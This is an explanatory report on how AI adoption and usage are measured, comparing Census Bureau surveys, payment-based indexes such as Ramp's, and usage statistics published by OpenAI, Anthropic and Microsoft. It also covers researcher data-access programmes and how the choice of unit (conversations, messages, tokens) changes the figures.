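# Public Statistical Access to Private AI Platform Usage Data

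## What surveys miss and company records hold

Public statistical access to AI usage data is an arrangement in which a government statistics agency uses AI companies' records to produce public figures on who uses AI, how much, and for what. Usage data are a company's records of its users' accounts, messages, times of use, approximate locations, and tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and companies use for billing. Statistics agencies mostly rely on surveys instead, while private firms publish competing figures from their own records. As a result, estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9 to 78 percent.

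### How a survey becomes a statistic

Official statistics are figures that a public agency produces under legal rules on independence, method and confidentiality. The US Census Bureau, for example, works under Title 13 of the US Code. According to its *Information for Respondents to Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, that law requires the agency to keep a business's answers confidential and use them only for statistics.

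A business survey starts from a sampling frame, the list of all the firms it is meant to represent. The Census Bureau keeps such a list, the Business Register. Results are easier to coordinate when every business survey draws from one register, according to the National Academies' *Reengineering the Census Bureau's Annual Economic Surveys* (2018). The agency picks a sample from the frame and sends it questions. It then gives each reply a weight, the number of firms it represents.

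Suppose the agency samples one firm in five. Each sampled firm stands for itself and four others, so its weight is five. If only one in ten of the sampled firms replies, the agency multiplies each respondent's weight by ten, to fifty. The published percentage is the total weight of the firms that answered yes divided by the total weight of all the firms that answered the question.

Microdata are records that each describe a single person, firm or conversation, such as one firm's completed survey form. Aggregates are counts, shares or averages over many records, such as a published percentage. Agencies publish aggregates and restrict access to microdata, but microdata are far more useful to analysts. An analyst can use them to check whether the firms that adopted AI later hired fewer people, which is impossible with a table of totals.

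### The Business Trends and Outlook Survey

The Census Bureau tracks AI mainly through the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has included questions on AI since September 2023. According to *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau samples about 1.2 million employer businesses each year, excluding farms and a few other categories, and splits them into six panels of about 200,000. A different panel receives the questionnaire every two weeks, so each firm receives it once every 12 weeks. The Bureau also publishes results every two weeks, which is very fast for official statistics.

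Participation is voluntary, and most firms decline. Nathan Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, puts the response rate at about 10 to 15 percent in a review of the available measures (Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 117,000 businesses, around 10 percent of the sample, answered when the Bureau added a longer set of AI questions between November 2025 and February 2026. An ordinary two-week round gets closer to 20,000 replies, so each one represents about 300 of the country's roughly six million firms.

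The Bureau corrects for nonresponse by adjusting the weights twice, once within groups of the same state and firm size and once within groups of the same sector and firm size. It does not adjust for all three traits together because many of the resulting groups would have fewer than ten respondents. The correction works if the firms that reply resemble the firms in their groups that don't, which nobody can verify from the replies alone. If 10 percent of sampled firms respond and 18 percent of those use AI, the true share in the sample could in principle be anywhere from about 2 to 92 percent, depending on how many of the other firms use AI. Neither extreme is remotely plausible, but the published margin of error doesn't help narrow the range because, as the Bureau itself warns, it reflects only sampling error and ignores systematic bias.

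Surveys also lose detail when they receive few replies. The Bureau withholds an estimate when its standard error is more than half the estimate, and may withhold others to protect confidentiality. Goldschlag finds that about 28 percent of the state-level observations are missing.

### The rewording of November 2025

Until autumn 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services." Measured use rose from about 4 percent in late 2023 to about 10 percent in September 2025. On November 17, 2025, the Bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions," and the figure rose to 17 percent.

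Very little of that jump can be real growth. Under the old question, use had risen by 3.9 percentage points over a whole year, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff note. The payments company Ramp argued in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the old wording had confused firms that make no physical goods and had missed AI in finance, sales and customer service. The sector figures support at least the second complaint. Manufacturers do make physical goods, yet manufacturing had the biggest proportional rise of the five large industries Allen compares, 159 percent, apparently because factories were using AI in the office. Bonney and colleagues likewise find that firms that use AI apply it most often to sales and marketing, and that production is among the least common uses.

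The Bureau changed the wording again for collections from October 19, 2026, this time to comply with an executive order. The programmer Willison (2026) documents in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)." So far the new name seems to have had little effect on the results. A table of the Bureau's results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows 24.6 percent of businesses using AI in the last round before the change, then 24.2 percent, then 25.0 percent for the two weeks to November 1, 2026. Two rounds are too few to rule out a small effect.

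That 25 percent rate varies considerably by firm size. In Willison's averages of the six rounds up to October 4, use was 40.7 percent among firms with 250 or more employees and 21.1 percent among firms with five to nine.

### Why the estimates run from 9 to 78 percent

The lower end of Goldschlag's range is the Census Bureau's 2025 average under the old question. The upper end comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses that survey as the American part of a four-country study and notes that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. Most of the gap between the two ends of Goldschlag's range can be explained.

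The rewording accounts for the difference between 9 percent and about 18 percent, the Bureau's figure for December 2025. Weighting by employment raises the figure further. An agency can count every firm once, or it can weight each firm by its number of employees, which gives the share of workers whose employer uses AI. Allen reports that firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9 percent of US firms but employ 56.2 percent of workers. Suppose that 40 percent of those large firms and 20 percent of all the others use AI. Counting each firm once gives 20.2 percent, while weighting by employees gives 31.2 percent. Bonney and colleagues find a similar gap for November 2025 to January 2026, when 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment.

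The 78 percent is also weighted by employment, although Goldschlag's chart presents it as a percentage of businesses. When every responding firm counts equally, Allen puts the figure at 69.4 percent. That is still nearly four times the Census number, most likely because of the mix of firms in the sample. Of the 1,032 responses, 27.4 percent came from firms with 250 or more employees. John Haltiwanger, an economist who worked on the Census study, tested this explanation and reported the result in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). When the Census team adjusted its own data to have a mix of firm sizes and industries similar to the executive surveys, it found adoption rates of 50 to 70 percent.

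The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in definitions and in who answers the surveys. The Atlanta Fed counted use of any of seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, and the employment-weighted figure for text generation with large language models alone was 54 percent. Executives may also know more about their firms than whoever fills in a Census form. In late 2025, about 10 to 11 percent of Census respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. Allen also suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use, though nobody has measured how much this matters.

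Surveys of workers give another number. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a household survey run by academic economists, about 41 percent of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their jobs. A random sample of workers includes many employees of large firms. Some workers also use AI at firms that have not adopted it. Bonney and colleagues find that workers use AI in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms report using it in a business function.

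### The Ramp index

Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment, so it can see which of its customers pay AI companies. Its AI Index is the share of customers with paid subscriptions to AI models, platforms or tools. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) puts the index at 45 percent in November 2025. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) puts it at 50.4 percent in March 2026 and compares it with a government estimate of 18.9 percent. The trade publication TechInformed reports that the index had reached 56 percent by July 2026, in a dataset of more than 70,000 businesses.

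Ramp argues that spending records are more reliable evidence of AI use than survey answers. The argument has some merit, but the comparison with the Census figure is a reason for doubt. Firms that pay for AI almost certainly use it, and many firms use free tools, so Ramp's figure for paying firms should be lower than the Census figure for firms using AI. Instead, it is more than twice as high. Unless Census respondents greatly underreport their AI use, Ramp's customers must differ from other businesses.

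JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracked payments by 4.6 million small firms with Chase accounts between 2019 and 2025. About 12 percent of the firms paid for generative AI in 2025, while the other set of payment records puts the figure for that year at 45 percent. The bank's sample is also skewed, since it contains only small firms and includes many without employees, which adopt AI less. The difference between the two figures is largely due to coverage, the part of the whole population that a data source includes.

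| Source | Whom it covers | What counts as using AI | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | Employer businesses, each counted once | AI in producing goods or services | 2025 average | 9% |
| JPMorganChase | Small firms with Chase accounts | A payment for generative AI | 2025 | 12% |
| Census Bureau, new question | Employer businesses, each counted once | AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% |
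| Census Bureau, new question | Employer businesses, weighted by employees | AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individual workers | Generative AI for one's job | November 2025 | 41% |
| Ramp | Ramp's business customers | A paid AI subscription | November 2025 | 45% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms of surveyed executives, weighted by employees | Any of seven technologies | November 2025 | 78% |

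The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has added the index to its public database. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) announced that more than half of all businesses were paying for AI as of September 2026, but the series title in the database refers only to adoption by "Ramp Businesses." Unless the index is reweighted to match the whole economy, it can't support claims about businesses in general. It is still a useful guide to the timing of changes among the firms it covers.

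### What company records add, and what they leave out

The Census Bureau's core question is yes-or-no, so a firm where one person drafts an occasional email counts the same as a firm that runs its software development on AI. Spending records show how much firms differ. In Ramp's summer 2026 report, the median firm among the top 1 percent of adopters spent $7,401 per employee per month on AI, according to TechInformed, and the median adopter spent $12. Allen points out that judging whether the huge investment in AI infrastructure can last would require knowing how many tokens customers consume and at what price. AI companies have these figures because they use them for billing.

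AI companies log messages from free accounts as well as paid ones, so their records also cover free use, which payment records miss entirely. In a paper summarized in Central Banking's *National statistics need reform to capture AI impact*, the economists Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz argue that gross domestic product misses it too. The messages also show what tasks people use AI for. The Census Bureau can ask about tasks only from a fixed list, and has done so at length only twice, in the winters of 2023–24 and 2025–26. AI companies can sort the actual conversations by task, and several already publish the results.

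Company records accumulate without anyone filling in a form. During the federal shutdown of autumn 2025, the Census Bureau collected nothing for the six weeks from October 6 to November 16, and it will not collect the missing data later. The Annual Business Survey, a larger Census survey, is slower. Its answers about AI use in 2020 to 2022 appeared in the fall of 2024. Company data are available sooner but do get revised. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Ramp raised its July 2026 estimate of spending by the top 1 percent from about $7,400 to $8,000 per employee after adding late transactions.

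Company records can also show AI use in smaller areas than surveys do. The Bureau publishes results for states and the 25 largest metropolitan areas. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, estimated AI use for individual counties from Microsoft's records of activity on major AI services. Their county figures are partly inferred, using a statistical model that draws on data from neighboring counties, because many counties have few observations and internet addresses only roughly indicate where people are.

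Company records have different gaps from surveys. A company has no record of people who never use its product, so it cannot calculate the share of a population that uses AI without an outside figure for the size of that population. It also cannot see who its competitors' customers are. In August 2026, 43.8 percent of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic and 39.8 percent paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 83.6 percent, but only about 56 percent of the businesses paid any AI company a month earlier, so roughly a quarter or more must have paid both. Neither AI company could calculate that overlap from its own records, and adding their customer counts together would count those businesses twice.

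Effects on jobs are even harder to measure from conversation records, which contain no payroll data. A firm that uses AI heavily may be hiring or shrinking. Surveys do cover job effects, and in the Census supplement only 2 percent of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI. Haltiwanger cautions that this describes one winter during a period of rapid change. Goldschlag proposes combining the two kinds of source. AI companies would share lists of their business customers with the statistical agencies, which would match them to employment records under existing confidentiality law. The agencies could then compare hiring at firms that buy AI with hiring at other firms.

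### Better surveys: the AI DATA Act

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act (S. 4742), would rely on surveys alone. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the bill on June 10, 2026, with Senators Banks and Young as cosponsors. One reason for it, according to his office's *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (2026), is that some of the government's most important labor market surveys are not expressly authorized by statute, which leaves them vulnerable.

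The bill would require the Census Bureau to ask about AI adoption and its workforce effects in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey and to publish the answers every quarter. It would also write into law a monthly survey of job openings, hiring and separations, a household survey of how people spend their time, and studies that follow the same people for years. The Secretaries of Labor and Commerce would combine the results in an annual report on AI and the workforce. The authority for the AI questions and the report would lapse after ten years.

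These provisions would make it harder for a future administration to drop the AI questions, and the job data would fill a gap that usage data cannot. They would do less about the survey's weakest point, its low response rate, because the bill does not require businesses to respond and the Bureau would still depend on the one firm in ten that does. The bill also does not require AI companies to share their records.

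## What AI companies already publish about use

Some AI companies voluntarily publish tables built from their users' conversations. The two regular series are OpenAI Signals, which covers ChatGPT, and the Anthropic Economic Index, which covers Claude. Both companies calculate their published percentages in roughly the same way. They decide which records are eligible, take a random sample, remove identifying details, use an AI model to label each record, and drop or merge categories that are too small. A statistics agency with access to the same logs would have to make the same choices.

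### OpenAI Signals

Signals grew out of *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper that OpenAI economists and their academic coauthors released in September 2025. According to Sherwood News, they randomly sampled about one million messages sent from May 2024 to June 2025 by logged-in adults who had not opted out of sharing their messages for training. About half of messages were unrelated to work in June 2024, and 73 percent were a year later.

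In February 2026 OpenAI turned the study into a regular series called Signals. It promised quarterly updates and presented the series as a complement to official statistics (OpenAI, 2026).

According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, a message from a free ChatGPT account can appear in the first data release only if the user sent it between July 2024 and December 2025 and has not opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages. OpenAI leaves out messages from deleted conversations, from closed or banned accounts, and from users who have said they are under 18. It also leaves out everything from enterprise accounts.

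OpenAI acknowledges that excluding enterprise accounts probably makes business use look smaller than it is. The exclusion could also distort the trend. If a firm moves its staff from personal accounts to an enterprise plan, their messages disappear from Signals and the measured share of work use falls, even though nobody is using AI less. People who opt out of training are also excluded. They may differ from other users, perhaps because they discuss confidential work, and the methodology does not give their number. Minors are excluded by declared age, so a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 stays in the sample. OpenAI describes the sample both as accounts with a declared age of at least 18 and as all accounts except those of self-reported minors, so it is unclear whether accounts with no declared age are included.

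OpenAI randomly samples 100,000 eligible messages for each month, or 1.8 million for the 18 months of the first release. (The 2025 paper sampled by conversation, so its shares differ somewhat.) The monthly sample is large enough for worldwide figures, with a sampling margin of error of only about 0.3 percentage points for a share near 50 percent, but it can be too small for smaller places. If 15 percent of messages came from the United States and a small state sent 0.2 percent of those, the monthly sample would contain 30 messages from that state, too few to split by topic. This is presumably why the first release gives topics by state only for 2025 as a whole.

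OpenAI then weights the messages by day, because the table it samples from captures a varying share of ChatGPT's traffic. If a day accounted for 4 percent of the month's messages but only 3.2 percent of the sample, each message from that day would count 1.25 times. No weight exceeds 1.5, so the correction is small. Unlike the Census Bureau's survey weights, these make the sample match only ChatGPT's traffic.

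An internal AI tool next removes personal information from the text, and OpenAI separates the message from the account. OpenAI has to keep a few facts about the sender with each message, since the published tables break use down by age group, subscription plan, country, and whether the sender's first name is typically masculine or feminine. OpenAI determines location from the sender's IP address, which can give the wrong place for people on mobile networks or virtual private networks.

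A classifier, a model that assigns each message to a category, labels the message without any researcher reading it. OpenAI uses its small model gpt-5-mini, which receives the message along with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation, each cut off at 5,000 characters. A separate prompt produces each label. The prompt for work use gives "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a message that is probably part of work, so the woman's message would almost certainly count as work. It would also count as "doing," rather than "asking" for information or "expressing" a feeling, because she wants ChatGPT to produce something. A third prompt picks one of 24 detailed topics, which OpenAI combines into seven broad ones. Her message would fall under writing. For US messages, a fourth label assigns a work activity from O*NET, the US database of occupations.

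OpenAI checked the classifier by comparing its labels with human judgments on WildChat, a public set of conversations with a third-party chatbot. People could read these conversations because the users had agreed to share them for research. But a classifier that does well on WildChat may do worse on a company's own traffic. Anthropic (2026) tested classification questions on WildChat before running them on Claude conversations, and some that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's skew toward casual and creative use. The problem may be smaller for ChatGPT, since most messages from its personal accounts are also unrelated to work. Finding out would require people to read ChatGPT messages, which OpenAI has chosen not to allow.

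In the last step, OpenAI protects small groups by merging rare work activities into an "Other" category and leaving out countries with too little data. It also adds random noise to the counts before calculating shares, which makes it hard to learn anything about a single message from the tables. The data dictionary for the first release lists 16 files, all free to reuse with attribution, and includes the full classifier prompts.

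Every figure in those files is a share or a rank. The file on US states, for example, ranks them by messages per person but does not give the number of messages sent. This makes growth hard to measure. In the 2025 paper, the share of messages related to work fell from about half to 27 percent in a year. The number of work messages rose 3.4-fold over that year, but non-work messages grew about eightfold. Someone with only the shares could easily conclude that people were using ChatGPT less for work.

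### What version 3.0 changed

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on October 26, presents the current version, 3.0. The series now runs to September 2026, nine months longer than in the first release, and the figures for US states cover early 2025 through the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI now calls the data "individual" instead of "consumer," but they still cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI also now states that they exclude Codex, its coding agent. It publishes figures on organizations separately, as Enterprise Signals.

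The Codex exclusion will matter more as AI companies shift from chat to agents. If programmers move their work from the chat window to Codex, the share of ChatGPT messages about technical help will fall even as programming with AI rises. Publishing enterprise data separately also doesn't give readers a single figure for all use. If 30 percent of individual messages and 95 percent of enterprise messages were for work, the combined share could be anywhere between those two numbers, depending on how many messages each group sent. The charts in version 3.0 still show only shares and rankings, so readers can't calculate it.

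The documentation for OpenAI Signals makes it hard to trace changes between versions. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) can be cited directly, whereas users of the first release had to cite the 2025 paper. But the download page no longer explains the method, referring readers to an attached data dictionary, and it does not list what is new. Statistics agencies usually announce a change of method and explain how it affects the series. Users of the Census Bureau's AI question needed such an explanation when its wording changed.

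### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic released the first edition of its index in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and the second in March. The third, in September, added geography and business use. Three more followed in January, March and June 2026.

Each edition relies on Anthropic Insights, a tool originally called Clio. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how it works. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed list of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, about each one. Some facets, such as whether a conversation is for work, coursework or personal use, have set answers, which the tool counts. Others, such as what task the user is working on, are open-ended. For the complaint to human resources, the answer might be "rewriting a complaint about unfair scheduling." The tool groups similar answers into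 clusters, and Claude gives each cluster a short description and a name, perhaps "edit workplace correspondence." Anthropic's staff see the descriptions and the counts but never the conversations.

The tool deletes any cluster with fewer than a minimum number of conversations or accounts, but readers can sometimes still work out a small number. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70 percent show low frustration and 29 percent show medium. The remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if the table omits that category. Anthropic doesn't regard this kind of inference as a privacy violation unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, group or organization.

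The larger problem with Clio is that Claude answers every question about every conversation, even when the text offers no basis for an answer. Anthropic warns that if a facet concerned users' attitudes to running, Claude might infer that someone who asked for book recommendations prefers sedentary activities. Similarly, when asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will report trivial flaws in good ones. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option. An agency would have to check the wording of these questions as carefully as it checks survey questions.

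#### What the January 2026 edition measured

The early editions mainly recorded which O*NET tasks people brought to Claude and how they worked with it. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation when the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation when the user works through it with Claude or tries to learn something. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) added what it calls economic primitives, which cover five further aspects of each conversation:

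- how complex the task is, including how long a person would need to do it without AI
- the skill involved, measured partly by the years of education needed to understand the prompt and the reply
- whether the purpose is work, coursework or personal
- how much Claude decides for itself
- whether Claude succeeded

The sample was one million conversations from the Free, Pro and Max plans and one million records from the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Both came from one week in November 2025. The API sample is an advantage over Signals because it includes business use. However, it covers only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so it misses firms that reach Claude through another company's platform.

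About 46 percent of conversations on the consumer plans were for work, compared with 74 percent of API records. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67 percent of the consumer conversations and 49 percent of the API records. Part of that gap in success may arise because Anthropic can't link an API request to earlier ones and sees only one request and one reply at a time, while a chat shows the user correcting Claude until the result is right.

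Anthropic describes the new measures as accurate in direction but not exact. For consumer chats, it compared the classifiers with a human researcher's ratings of a small set of conversations, which it had permission to read because users had sent feedback on them. For the API, it used internal and synthetic data. People who send feedback may be unusually pleased or annoyed, so a classifier of success could be more or less accurate on their conversations than on those of ordinary users. Anthropic has one outside check on the education measure, which rises with the share of college graduates in the corresponding occupations. The success measure is harder to check because Claude is grading its own work.

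Comparisons over time also depend on the classifier. Between August and November 2025, the automated share of consumer conversations fell by four percentage points to 45 percent, and the augmented share rose by five points to 52 percent. Anthropic suggests that new product features may have encouraged people to collaborate more. It also switched its classifier from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 between the two reports. Anthropic says such switches tend to have modest effects, but the changes in the shares are small enough that the switch could explain some of them. Labeling one sample with both models and publishing the difference would show how much of the shift came from the classifier.

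Anthropic publishes an index that divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Denmark scores 2.1, meaning its share of use is 2.1 times its share of that population. An analyst can learn more from this index than from the rankings in Signals, because it shows how far apart two countries are. When Anthropic compares work, coursework and personal use across countries, it leaves out those with fewer than 200 conversations in the sample.

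#### What changed in June 2026

The fifth edition of Anthropic's report on Claude use covered February 2026, according to the company's *Economic Research*. The first five editions each used a sample from seven days. With the sixth, in June, Anthropic began sampling some conversations every day, and it can now follow use by the hour.

The new data show that a single week can mislead. Personal use made up about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and almost 50 percent on weekends. A full week includes both but misses seasonal changes. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. School terms probably have a similar effect on coursework. If so, the comparison between August and November 2025 mixed a seasonal change with a trend. Official statistics agencies routinely adjust for seasons, but they need several years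 of data, and Anthropic has only just begun to collect a continuous series.

The June edition also added a classifier for what each conversation produces. It sorts outputs into more than 30 types and identified an output in 93 percent of conversations, most often an explanation (17 percent) or a document or report (15 percent). Anthropic now publishes one set of monthly figures for chat and Cowork, its agent for office tasks, and another for the API.

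Some of the June findings cover token use, which Allen said economists need data on to judge whether AI investment can last. Conversations matched to marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens as those matched to editors' tasks, and building an app takes more than three times as many as the median conversation. These figures are all relative and would look the same if total token use doubled, so economists cannot use them to answer Allen's question.

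Anthropic also linked usage records to a survey for the first time. It asked Claude users about their jobs and expectations, then matched the answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions. Agencies would like to make this kind of match because it connects people's use of AI to what happens to them at work. The respondents differ greatly from the general population. Roughly 30 percent work in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4 percent of US employment, and only 12 percent are women. On ChatGPT, users with typically feminine names sent more than half of messages in July 2025, according to Sherwood News. The Claude figure comes from a survey and the ChatGPT figure is inferred from first names, but a gap this large suggests that neither company's users represent AI users as a whole.

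In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard for the index still listed June 26 as the date of its last update. The company has published narrower studies since that update. One, released on November 5, examined 207,049 sessions of research use and found that data analysis accounted for 33.7 percent of Claude sessions and 48.1 percent of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

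### Microsoft's Copilot study

A one-off Microsoft study, *Working with AI* (Tomlinson et al., 2025), analyzed 200,000 anonymized conversations that people in the United States had with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, between January and September 2024. Like OpenAI, Microsoft labeled conversations with O*NET work activities, but it gave each conversation two sets of labels, one for what the user was trying to do and one for what the AI did. For example, when someone asks how to print a document, the user is trying to operate office equipment and the AI is teaching them to use it. The two sets shared no labels in 40 percent of conversations.

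That result shows how matching conversations to jobs can mislead. If the study had recorded only the user's side, the printing question would have counted as evidence that AI operates printers. The study leaves out the Copilot tools that Microsoft sells to businesses, so it has the same gap as Signals.

The companies' results sometimes agree where they can be compared. Anthropic found in January that coursework makes up a larger share of Claude use in poorer countries and personal use a larger share in richer ones. It noted that separate Microsoft research had found the same pattern for school and leisure. The two companies have different products and customers, so their agreement is unlikely to be an accident and is better evidence than either result alone.

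### Access for outside researchers

In all of these releases the company chooses the questions. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, argued in *Grounding AI Policy* that policymakers were writing rules for AI with little evidence of how people use it, and that outside researchers should be able to study usage data in ways that protect users' privacy. Two company programs in 2026 went some way toward this.

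Anthropic's pilot came closer. Starting in February 2026, the company worked with labs at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote its own questions, tested them on WildChat, and then had Anthropic run them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The teams did not see any of those 250,000 conversations. The agreements let Anthropic review the work only for users' privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The teams may publish findings that embarrass the company.

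Anthropic still picked partners it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs, and made the final decision on what data to share. Its staff read every cluster description and removed or altered between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of each team's clusters, mostly ones that described how users got around its safeguards. They also dropped one of the Oxford team's questions because a badly phrased prompt had probably made its results misleading. Nobody outside the company can verify these decisions, but Anthropic has published the exact output each team received, so anyone can check the researchers' analysis of it.

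Before publication, Anthropic gave the clusters to a privacy lab at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. The lab did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description included some of the tool's distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will make the data safer but less detailed.

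Previous research had suggested that people keep consequential tasks for themselves, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo. But in the pilot, the Stanford team found that more than half of conversations involved handing such tasks to Claude.

OpenAI launched its own program, the Economic Research Exchange, on June 8, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers submit proposals, and OpenAI selects among them partly by how relevant they are to its economics team's priorities. OpenAI offers each project a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to approved usage data under a nondisclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026). The data never include conversations. The researchers or their assistants do the analysis, which gives them more direct contact with the data than Anthropic's partners had. By August, OpenAI had chosen 14 individuals or teams, nearly all of them university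 economists and other academics, and none of them a statistics agency.

OpenAI says that researchers keep their independence in design and analysis, but they must share intermediate findings with its economics team and coordinate publication with OpenAI to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context." Accuracy, privacy and legal compliance resemble Anthropic's grounds for review. "Appropriate context" is broad enough to cover a request to soften an unwelcome finding, and the call for proposals does not specify what happens if the two sides disagree. An academic might accept these terms in return for data that nobody else has, but a statistics agency probably could not, because its independence rules are meant to keep the subjects of its figures from influencing how it presents them.

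| Release | What it covers | What it omits | What outsiders can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Signals, version 3.0 | Messages on individual ChatGPT plans, July 2024 to September 2026 | Enterprise accounts, Codex, self-reported minors, people who opted out of training; total messages | The charts, from downloadable files; the labeling method, on public conversations |
| Anthropic Economic Index, June 2026 | Claude chat, Cowork, Claude Code and direct API traffic | Use through other companies' platforms; absolute token use | The published shares, from downloadable data; not the labels on real conversations |
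| Microsoft's Copilot study | 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, January to September 2024 | Copilot tools for businesses; anything after September 2024 | Analysis of the published results by occupation; not the labels |
| Anthropic pilot for outside researchers | About 250,000 conversations per team, April and May 2026 | Team, Enterprise and API customers; clusters that Anthropic removed | Each team's analysis, from the exact output it received |
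| OpenAI Economic Research Exchange | Approved usage data for 14 projects | Conversations | Little, unless OpenAI releases the data, which are under nondisclosure agreements |

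## Units and categories that companies can share

Two AI companies with identical logs can publish different but correct figures if they count different units. Suppose each has records of the same 1,000 conversations. In 100 of them the user is coding and sends 20 messages, and in the other 900 the user wants help with writing and sends two. A company that counts conversations would report that coding makes up 10 percent of use. A company that counts messages would report 53 percent, because coding accounts for 2,000 of the 3,800 messages. A reader comparing the figures might wrongly conclude that the companies had very different customers.

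OpenAI made this change between its 2025 paper and the Signals series. For the paper, it drew conversations at random and then picked one message from each, so a 20-message conversation was as likely to supply a message as a two-message one. For Signals, it draws at random from all messages, which gives the longer conversation ten times the chance. OpenAI doesn't report how much this changed its shares or in which direction, but it should have raised the shares of topics that people discuss at length and lowered those of topics where they ask only one question. The methodology page is confusing on this point because it describes the monthly sample as 100,000 conversations just before explaining that OpenAI samples messages.

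### Five ways to count the same day

The unit matters more now that a person can give an AI agent one instruction and leave it running for hours. For example, a programmer might tell an agent to fix a failing program, and the agent might call its model 200 times over the next three hours. On the same day, an editor might have five chats with a chatbot and send six messages in each.

| Unit | Programmer with an agent | Editor with a chatbot |
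|---|---|---|
| Active users | 1 | 1 |
| Conversations | 1 | 5 |
| Messages sent | 1 | 30 |
| Tokens, new text only | 200,000 | 15,000 |
| Tokens, including reread text | 20.1 million | 52,500 |
| Spending | $10 | $1 |

The token rows differ so much because the software usually sends the model the whole text so far at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *t* tokens, the model processes a total of *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. If each of the agent's 200 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the total is 1,000 × 200 × 201/2, or 20.1 million. If each chat message and its reply add 500 tokens, a six-message chat comes to 10,500 and five of them come to 52,500. The spending row is based on the assumptions that the programmer's firm pays 50 cents per million tokens, and that the editor has a $20 monthly subscription and works 20 days a month.

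The editor uses AI 30 times as much as the programmer if usage is measured in messages, but the programmer uses it about 380 times as much if usage is measured in tokens processed.

A count of active users treats light and heavy users the same, so it overstates the use of people who barely touch the product. It also counts someone with a work account and a personal account twice. The time window matters too. *Counting AI*, a Brookings article by the economists Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, reports that in the last quarter of 2025, nearly 26 percent of the workers in a Gallup panel used AI daily or frequently during the week, and another 19 percent used it at least sometimes during the year. A headline could therefore put the share of workers who use AI at 26 or 45 percent.

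The number of conversations depends on users' habits and on product design. Someone who opens a new chat for every question produces dozens of conversations in a month, while someone who asks the same questions in one thread produces one. If a company changes its app to start a new thread each morning, its conversation count rises even though people are using the app the same way.

Message counts overstate use when conversations go badly. A user who corrects the model four times sends five messages where a better model would have needed one, so improving the model can look like a decline in use. Message counts also miss most of what agents do. An agent that runs on a schedule may work for a whole day without anyone sending it a message.

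Token counts overstate work on long texts, and they depend on whether a company includes the text that its model rereads. Including it raises the count a hundredfold in the programmer's case. In the 1,000 conversations, if each message and its reply add 500 tokens, coding accounts for 89 percent of tokens when reread text is included, compared with 53 percent of messages and 10 percent of conversations.

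Both causes of high token counts are growing. An Alibaba Cloud vice president said at a 2026 industry expo that agents had overtaken people in token use that February, according to the Chinese newspaper 中国城市报 (2026). Models also accept much longer texts. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, monitored AI services from January to August 2026. It found that 95.7 percent of the models could take in at least 200,000 tokens at once, up more than 76 percentage points since the end of 2025, according to a news account, 澎湃新闻's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026).

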